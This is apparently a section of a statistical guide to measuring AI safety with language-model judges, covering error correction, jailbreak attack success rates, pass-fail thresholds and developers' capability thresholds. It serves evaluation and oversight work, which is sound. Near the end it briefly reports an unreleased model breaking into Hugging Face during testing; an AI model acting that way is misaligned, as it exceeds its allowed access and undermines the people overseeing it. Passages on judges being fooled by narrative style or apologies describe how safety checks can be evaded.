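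For judges that always commit to one of two labels, all of these metrics come from the same four counts, and a tester can choose between them by the question at hand:

| Question | Metric | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge match the reference labels on this sample? | Accuracy | A judge that never flags scores well when harm is rare |
| Do two raters agree more than their flag rates alone would produce? | Cohen's kappa | Falls as one label comes to dominate |
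| What would kappa be if labels and errors were evenly split? | PABAK | Repeats accuracy on another scale |
| How far do two raters agree, if lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing? | Gwet's AC1 | Can be near 1 for unrelated labels |
| How much of a true difference between models survives the judge? | J or balanced accuracy | Needs correct reference labels and stable error rates |
| How closely do the flags track harm in this mix, and how many responses will a comparison need? | Phi (Matthews) | Not comparable across datasets with different prevalence |
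| How many harmful responses does the judge miss? | Sensitivity | Perfect for a judge that flags everything |
| How many flags are false? | Precision, the share of flags that are correct | Depends strongly on prevalence |
| Which judge does the least damage in use? | Expected cost | The tester has to state the costs |

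## Estimating a violation rate from an imperfect judge

When a violation rate comes from a judge's flags, false alarms push it above the true rate and misses push it below. With x again for the true rate, and Se and Sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity,

measured rate − true rate = (1 − x)(1 − Sp) − x(1 − Se)

False positives and false negatives cancel only when they are equally numerous. For Judge B (80% sensitivity, 96% specificity), this happens at a true violation rate of 16.7%. Judge B overstates the violation rate when the true rate is below 16.7% and understates it when the true rate is above. In most safety tests of recent models, the true rate is well below 16.7%.

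A judge with high accuracy can still give a biased violation rate, because accuracy depends on the total number of errors, while the bias depends on the difference between the number of false positives and false negatives. For example, when 1% of responses are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% labels 98.8% of all responses correctly but flags 1.8% as harmful, nearly double the true rate.

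The judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. Judge B turns true rates of 2% and 6% into measured rates of 5.5% and 8.6%. The second model misbehaves three times as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about one and a half times as high. A developer who cut its model's violation rate from 6% to 2% would measure a fall of about a third instead of two thirds.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

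Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard remedy, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every response were harmless. The denominator is Youden's J. In the running example, Judge B flags 7.8% of responses, which gives (0.078 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.038 / 0.76 = 5.0%, the true rate. Judge A has a J of zero, so its flag rate cannot be corrected.

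The recovery is exact here only because the error rates and the measured rate come from the same table. In practice, testers estimate sensitivity and specificity on a human-labelled reference set, then use those estimates to correct the judge's rate on new responses. The estimates have sampling error, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity may differ on the new responses.

### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

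Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and derive an interval for it. In large samples the variance of the corrected rate is

[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + x² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where y is the measured rate on n new responses, x is the corrected rate, and the reference set contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses. (For small samples they add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count.) Suppose Judge B flags 7.8% of 10,000 new responses, and testers know its error rates from 1,000 labelled ones, of which 50 are harmful. Those 1,000 are a random sample of the same kind of response.

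| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share that Judge B flags | 7.8% | 7.3% to 8.3% |
| Correction, with the error rates treated as exact | 5.0% | 4.3% to 5.7% |
| Correction, with their uncertainty included | 5.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Human labels on the 1,000 responses alone | 5.0% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.1% |

The interval in the first row is narrow and misses the true rate, and more responses would only narrow it around the wrong number. Treating the error rates as exact makes the corrected interval less than half as wide as it should be. About 70% of the variance in the third row comes from estimating specificity, because nearly all the responses are harmless and a small error in the false alarm rate affects them all. A reference set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless responses would therefore give a wider margin than the natural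 mix, 2.3 points instead of 1.9.

In the fourth row, human labels on 1,000 responses give a tighter interval than the correction does with those same labels plus 10,000 judgements. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, Judge B's corrected rate can be more precise than the human labels alone only if the true rate lies between about 10% and 69%, however many responses it labels. They checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

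Prediction-powered inference uses the same data more efficiently. It starts with the violation rate from the human labels on the reference set, then adds the judge's flag rate on the new responses minus its flag rate on the reference set. It weights this difference by how informative the judge is, so a poor judge has little influence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the simpler, unweighted version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their proof requires the reference set to be a random subset of the sample under study.

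The older Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful because of that requirement. Testers often add harmful examples to a reference set, or reuse one from an earlier model, so its share of harmful responses differs from the share in the new data. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the true rate at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the reference set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased.

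### Corrected rates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of the new responses than its estimated false alarm rate. If Judge B flags 35 of 1,000 responses, the formula gives (0.035 − 0.04) / 0.76, or −0.7%. This can happen by chance when harm is rare. It can also mean that the specificity estimated from the reference set is too low, or that the judge raises fewer false alarms on the new responses than on the reference set.

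The usual practice is to replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for a model that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false positive rate is therefore 3.2%, and any measured rate below that is corrected to zero. To get an interval, the study repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity.

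With three false alarms in 94 pairs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. A measured violation rate of 5% would then be consistent with a true violation rate from zero to about 4.5%. A safety tester who gets a corrected rate of zero should also report the upper end of the interval, because the zero may only reflect a small reference set.

### Tests on language-model judges

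Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that labelled 1,000 responses, with 200 more as a reference set. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

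However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is wide for comparing similar models, though they would be narrower for a rare event. The test was also easy in an important respect, because each trial randomly split a single pool of votes into a reference set and a test set, so the judge's error rates were bound to be nearly the same in both.

Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of the content people see breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, with error rates estimated on a validation set from the same period. In daily use they prefer the uncorrected rate and monitor the error rates over time. The uncorrected rate is reasonable for spotting week-to-week changes if the error rates hold steady,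 but it is a poor estimate of the actual share of violating content.

### When the judge's errors change

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the new responses as on the reference set. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that testers use the same judge and prompt for both, but they concede that the length or style of responses could make it false.

Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can make a comparison worse, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two language-model judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. They were much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). The shared correction widened Gemma's apparent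 deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

Applying one published sensitivity and specificity to every model couldn't have corrected the judge's ranking, because it only divides the raw gap between the models by J, which makes the gap larger and never reverses it. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference with labels from each model gave the right winner, though it put Gemma's lead at around 14 points instead of 4.8.

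Style alone can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles without changing their meaning. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Rewriting the responses in a narrative style raised the HarmBench judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, from 12% to 36%.

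The next table applies their error rates to a case where 10% of responses are harmful. The last column corrects the narrative-style rate with the error rates from the original style, as a tester who reused an old reference set would.

| Judge | Measured, original style | Measured, narrative style | Narrative style, corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 19.0% | −4.5% |
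| ShieldGemma | 14.0% | 6.6% | −8.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 20.4% | 26.0% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard | 20.6% | 14.2% | 2.6% |

The true rate is 10% throughout. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, at 93%, but would still give an estimate twice the true rate. The error rates are rough because each rests on only 50 responses, but the judges clearly don't all move in the same direction. A model that tends to write stories would look safer than it is under three of the judges and more dangerous under LLaMA Guard.

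Other surface features, such as apologies, can also sway judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer when the only difference was an added apology. Most preferred the apologetic one, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably more resistant to such features, so a good score on a reference set is weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate when a model apologises more. Changing the instructions may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that 13 judges seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of harm differed from their own.

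### The audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested safety judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses. (Its introduction once gives 6,442, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.) The responses came from four open models, which received 100 harmful requests either directly or through one of several attack methods. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of model and method, four judges were on average little better than guessing. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model. Moving the judges' cut-off for calling a response harmful didn't solve the problem.

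The "coin flip" result applies only to a filtered sample. People labelled only responses that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Accuracy over all responses would be a good deal higher. The labellers also counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm.

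The audit is better evidence about flagged responses, which are what attack success rates count. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of StrongREJECT's flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of its flags were correct. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) The paper then multiplies each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, to correct it for false flags. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

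Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision leaves out the harmful responses that the judge passed. For Judge B, it gives 7.8% × 40/78 = 4.0%, one percentage point below the true rate. Testers can estimate how many it misses by also labelling a random sample of the passed responses. The auditors considered this too expensive because so few of those responses would be harmful. Precision also changes with the share of harmful responses, so testers would need to remeasure it for each model and method.

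### Comparing attack success rates between papers

Papers that report attack success rates seldom use the same judge. With the four judges in the table above, two studies in which 10% of responses were harmful could report rates of 14% and 29%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that judges can differ because they define success differently or because they make different errors in applying the same definition. Even a single judge can rank two methods in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them.

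A model's measured violation rate depends on the judge's prompt as well as the judge model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept one set of responses to 400 harmful requests and one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed only the judge's prompt. All 12 prompts used the same definition of harm, yet DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Surface wording alone accounted for as much as 20 points. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't say which prompt was most accurate. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where the measured rate moved by up to 39.6 points, against 5.4 or less in every other category.

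False alarms do more damage when a tester samples several responses per request. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and a tester counts a request as a success if Judge B flags any of 50 responses to it. If errors were independent, 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%, of requests would have at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster on the same requests, which would lower the figure, but a judge that performs well on single responses can still be useless for this kind of count. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends checking the judge again at the level of whole requests.

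The requests also have to match the violation being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests about political activities that a well-known comparison had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be harmless in two. A success rate above 80% on such a list is weak evidence of how unsafe a model is. Correcting for the judge's errors can't fix this, because the testers set out to count the wrong thing.

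Publishing the judge's error counts is a partial remedy. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that take audio, compared its judge with people on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that it has, if anything, understated the benefit of the defence. With those error rates, the first conclusion holds for any true attack success rate below about 89%. The second also requires the judge to make errors at the same rates with and without the defence. That is doubtful, because a defence changes how a model refuses, and most of the judge's errors were harmless responses flagged because of their topic.

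Comparing two published rates properly would require running one judge, with one prompt, over the stored responses from both studies and having people label a random sample from each. The judge's error rates, reported separately for each model and method as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, would then show whether its errors differ between the two studies. Without stored responses or error counts, only large differences deserve much trust. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3 had the highest measured rate of the six models under all 12 prompts, but the order of the middle models depended on the prompt's wording.

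## Setting a pass or fail threshold

To turn a measured violation rate and its interval into a decision, a developer needs a rule with five parts: the metric, the threshold, the method of comparing the two, the sample size and the action that follows. The rule "Release the model if its violation rate is below 1%" includes a threshold and an action, but it doesn't specify whether the rate counts responses or requests, whether the sample is 100 or 100,000, or whether a measured rate of 0.9% with a wide margin of error passes.

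A model can pass or fail on the same data depending on how the developer compares the measured rate with the threshold. Suppose people label 1,000 responses and the threshold is 1%. The developer could pass the model if the measured rate is below 1%, only if the 95% upper bound is below 1%, or whenever the 95% lower bound is below 1%.

| Harmful responses | Lower bound | Upper bound | Measured rate decides | Upper bound decides | Lower bound decides |
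|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.8% | pass | pass | pass |
| 6 | 0.3% | 1.2% | pass | fail | pass |
| 14 | 0.8% | 2.2% | fail | fail | pass |

The upper-bound rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, while the lower-bound rule puts it on whoever doubts the model. The lower-bound rule also gives developers a reason to test very little, because a small sample makes it easier to pass. A model with 3 harmful responses out of 100 passes, since its lower bound is only 0.8%. A small sample makes it harder to pass under the upper-bound rule, which is a good reason to prefer that rule when wrongly releasing a model would do serious damage.

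### What a run without failures rules out

Sometimes a test turns up no failures at all. If each try fails independently with probability p, then n tries produce no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, 300 tries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would still pass all 300 about one time in 20.

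Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to public safety benchmarks. A run with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a 520-prompt run would still have no failures 59% of the time.

Demanding a perfect run is also hard on good models. A tester can allow a few failures and enlarge the sample, so that a model failing 1% of the time still passes no more than 5% of the time:

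| Failures allowed | Tries needed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

To have an 80% chance of passing the 299-try test, a model needs a true failure rate of about 0.07%, less than a tenth of the nominal threshold.

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 299 tries with no failures, sees one failure, and then runs 174 more tries to reach the second row has given the model two chances to pass. A model that fails 1% of the time passes this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

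Judge B from the running example wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses, so it would raise about 12 flags in 300 tries even for a model that never responded harmfully. People therefore have to review the flags. Even if they find that every flag is a false alarm, the upper bound rises from 1% to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, because Judge B catches only 80% of harmful responses.

The tries also have to be independent, and ten responses to the same request usually aren't. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 requests, ten responses each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 responses count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the correlation for the published figure.

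Kaur also found a case in which the unit of counting was unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses but counted failures by prompt. The figures give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a bad response. Users receive single responses, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

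### What a clean result supports

An upper bound is valid for any sample size, but it may be too high to be useful. Kaur therefore asks how far a clean result should move someone who is undecided between two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. The ratio of the two probabilities of a clean run is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p at 1% and 520 tries, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean run is nearly 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as it is if the true rate is 1%. With p at 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, and the test has shown almost nothing. Kaur's paper converts this into the number of clean tries that each claim requires:

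| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold evidence for the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Tenfold evidence for the lower rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold evidence for the lower rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A run with no failures on it supports every claim at 1%, only the twofold claim at 0.1%, and none at the lower rates. If a tester can run at most 100,000 tries, even a run with no failures can't give twofold evidence about rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur advises developers to state this limit for rare catastrophic harms and to rely on other kinds of evidence.

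The required strength of evidence depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and thinks before the test that the two hypotheses are equally likely. The evidence then has to favour the lower rate by 100 to 1, which takes 915 clean tries at 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. This is better than picking a round number, although the regulator still has to defend the figure of 100.

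Kaur's most surprising result is that, at a rate of 1% and 520 prompts, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. As Kaur acknowledges, both results point towards safety. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tries, so seeing only one failure also favours the lower rate. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a discovered harm. At rates below about 0.27%, a single failure counts against the model.

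The same arithmetic applies to human attackers who adapt as they go, with the whole campaign counting as one try. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign favours safety by 9 to 1. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. To estimate the success rate on unsafe models, testers would have to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never publish such a figure.

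All of these results concern only the prompts in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A run with no failures therefore doesn't bound failures in ordinary use without some further assumption. The comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

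### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Developers often want to show that a new model, or a new way of running a model, is no less safe than the old one. A common mistake is to test for a difference, find none that is statistically significant, and conclude that the two are the same. Small tests usually find no significant difference even when one exists. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts per model has a 23% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

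To show that two rates are practically the same, the tester first states a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the difference d is −m or lower and one against the hypothesis that it is +m or higher. With SE for the standard error of the difference, both tests succeed at the 5% level when

(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − d) / SE > 1.645

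This amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. A difference can therefore be significant and still be too small to matter. Gringras found that the critic scaffold lowered safety by a significant 0.8 points, less than the 2-point margin he had set beforehand. The next table shows the results of both kinds of test for several differences, using illustrative standard errors.

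| Difference (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.3 to −0.3 | yes | yes |
| −0.8 | 1.0 | −2.4 to 0.8 | no | no |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 to 0.3 | no | yes |
| −7.3 | 0.5 | −8.1 to −6.5 | yes | no |

People misreport the second row as "no difference". Its data are compatible with both a loss larger than the margin and a small gain, so the right conclusion is that the test was too small.

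The margin needs its own justification. A margin of two points may be negligible when about 76% of responses are safe, as in Gringras's tests, but it would allow a 1% violation rate to triple. Narrower margins also require more responses. If two models both have a violation rate of 5%, a tester needs about 2,000 responses from each for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other, and about 8,100 from each for a margin of 1 point.

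### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The most consequential thresholds are in the frameworks that AI companies publish for dangerous capabilities, and most of these thresholds describe abilities in words. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set capability thresholds. Microsoft explains that it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is still developing, whereas xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores.

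OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems or what success rate. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that OpenAI also bases its decision on a holistic judgement of all the evidence.

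Anthropic's thresholds for biology and chemistry work similarly. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For Mythos 5.2 in November, the company's graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, and asked what higher number would have changed the verdict.

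Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that when a model reaches one, the company must review a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level before any external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large internal deployments. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which are meant to catch less extreme risks earlier.

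There is a good case for defining thresholds in words, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve or are trained on the answers, while a description of the danger stays relevant. But outsiders can't check from the description alone whether a model has crossed the threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set "measurable" risk tiers, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer could keep the wording and state, before testing each model, which results would count as crossing the threshold.

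### Thresholds that changed, and readings that changed

In one minor case, Anthropic loosened two requirements of its safety framework after missing them. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed the framework's first year in October 2024 and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. It had also failed, in one area, to design its tests for the required safety margin, which was supposed to cover a sixfold scale-up, and it revised that requirement too. Anthropic's reasons were that rushed tests are worse and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself.

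OpenAI's former threshold for persuasion is a more important example. According to Samadi, the company pre-registered its thresholds for testing how far GPT-4o could change people's opinions. Voice conversations rated low risk and text "marginally" crossed into medium, so OpenAI rated the model medium overall. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and misuse investigations, because persuasion risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm. The critic thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because the old Critical level had covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The change came after the GPT-4o result, but the medium rating had not blocked the model's release, and OpenAI's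 published reasons don't link the two. Later models no longer faced a persuasion threshold under the framework.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on one ambiguous phrase. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. For that reason it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they reached the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the whole framework with version 3.0, citing what it had learned in two years and a wish for more transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep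 commitments that the company wouldn't follow, though it thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic and its competitors acted.

Version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the first meaning. Anthropic said that readers had asked for clarity and that the substance hadn't significantly changed. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without AI advancing twice as fast, and a threshold based on productivity would probably be easier to reach. Even with the clarified threshold, thezvi objected to the verdict on Mythos 5.2, partly because METR estimated that the speed-up inside Anthropic could be as much as threefold. That estimate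 concerned a different internal model, which he considered reasonably close in ability.

Public records don't settle whether Anthropic had seen test results for its next major models when it revised one of its thresholds. Version 3.3 of its framework, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the release of the models two weeks later, on 9 June. The change log gives no date for the biology tests on them. Anthropic did publish a marked-up copy of the revision, and its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists the new threshold among the changes.

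In its most serious case so far, OpenAI kept the threshold the same but changed its judgment of whether the model met it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) repeated the same two conditions for Critical and concluded that the model met them. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training, and built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. Replacing a test after seeing the score would normally be suspicious, but this replacement guarded against an inflated score, and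 the final verdict was stricter than the provisional one.

OpenAI had defined the threshold more clearly than the action that would follow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already complained that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Eleven days after the first Astra finding, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the decision both to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It reported that Astra refused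 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model, but did not state what refusal rate would have been too low. OpenAI kept the Critical category and applied it to another model in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### A threshold that no judge could meet

A threshold can still be a poor one even if it is fixed in advance and publicly registered. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes two sets of experiments that ended before they could test their main hypothesis, because the judge failed requirements the researchers had set for it.

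Researchers wanted to know whether a language model could tell from a partly written solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. The judge scored four candidate solutions to each problem. When the researchers repeated the requests, they required a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but got 0.400. In the later experiments, a judge ranked ten candidates per request. The researchers sent 100 identical requests again at least 24 hours later and required the same ranking at least 99% of the time, but got it 78% of the time. Every request had gone through, and the provider's records showed no change in the model.

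The ranking requirement failed although repeated scores typically differed by less than 0.01, well within the limit of 0.03. In 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so the judge gave them almost identical scores. The median of the smallest gaps between scores was about 3 in 10 billion, so tiny fluctuations were enough to reorder the solutions. Averaging more samples wouldn't have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 748,000 calls to the judge, and the design passed in none of 500 simulated runs.

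A different metric would have given a very different impression of the replay test. In the same 100 replays, the judge kept the same top candidate 95% of the time and the same order within 98.6% of pairs. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching metrics, so they reported a failure. They now recommend choosing a metric that matches how the ranking will be used. For example, a study that uses only the top candidate does not need a requirement on all ten.

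They recommend a fixed order of work:

1. Run a pilot that measures how much the judge's results vary when nothing has changed, and how far apart the things it has to distinguish are.
2. Simulate the requirement on a good judge and on a poor one. The good judge should pass at least 90% of the time and the poor one at most 10%.
3. Freeze the requirement only if the simulation separates the two.

The pilot has to come first because it shows whether the threshold can distinguish between the available judges. If a judge must match on at least 99 of 100 replays, one that truly repeats itself 99.5% of the time passes 91% of the time, and one that does so 95% of the time passes about 4% of the time, so the requirement looks excellent on paper. But when Zhu and Zhang tested models from four providers, the typical agreement between two runs on the same day was between 74% and 88%. A judge at 80% has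 practically no chance of passing, so the requirement could not separate good judges from poor ones among those available.

Zhu and Zhang conclude that a pilot of about 1,000 calls, or 2% of the nearly 53,000 they had attempted, would have shown that neither requirement could be met. They have direct evidence for the replay requirement, because a later study of the same size found typical agreement of about 80%. Their claim about the ranking requirement is a safe inference, because 29 of the 31 usable groups of candidates fell below the required value.

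That later study also illustrates equivalence testing. Typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference under 3 points as no real change. The 0.5-point difference met that rule, but only 87% of their resampled estimates fell within the margin, so the two one-sided tests would not have established equivalence. A second round over five days raised that share to 99.8%. Together, the two rounds are good evidence that waiting a day added little to the disagreement, at least on the days sampled.

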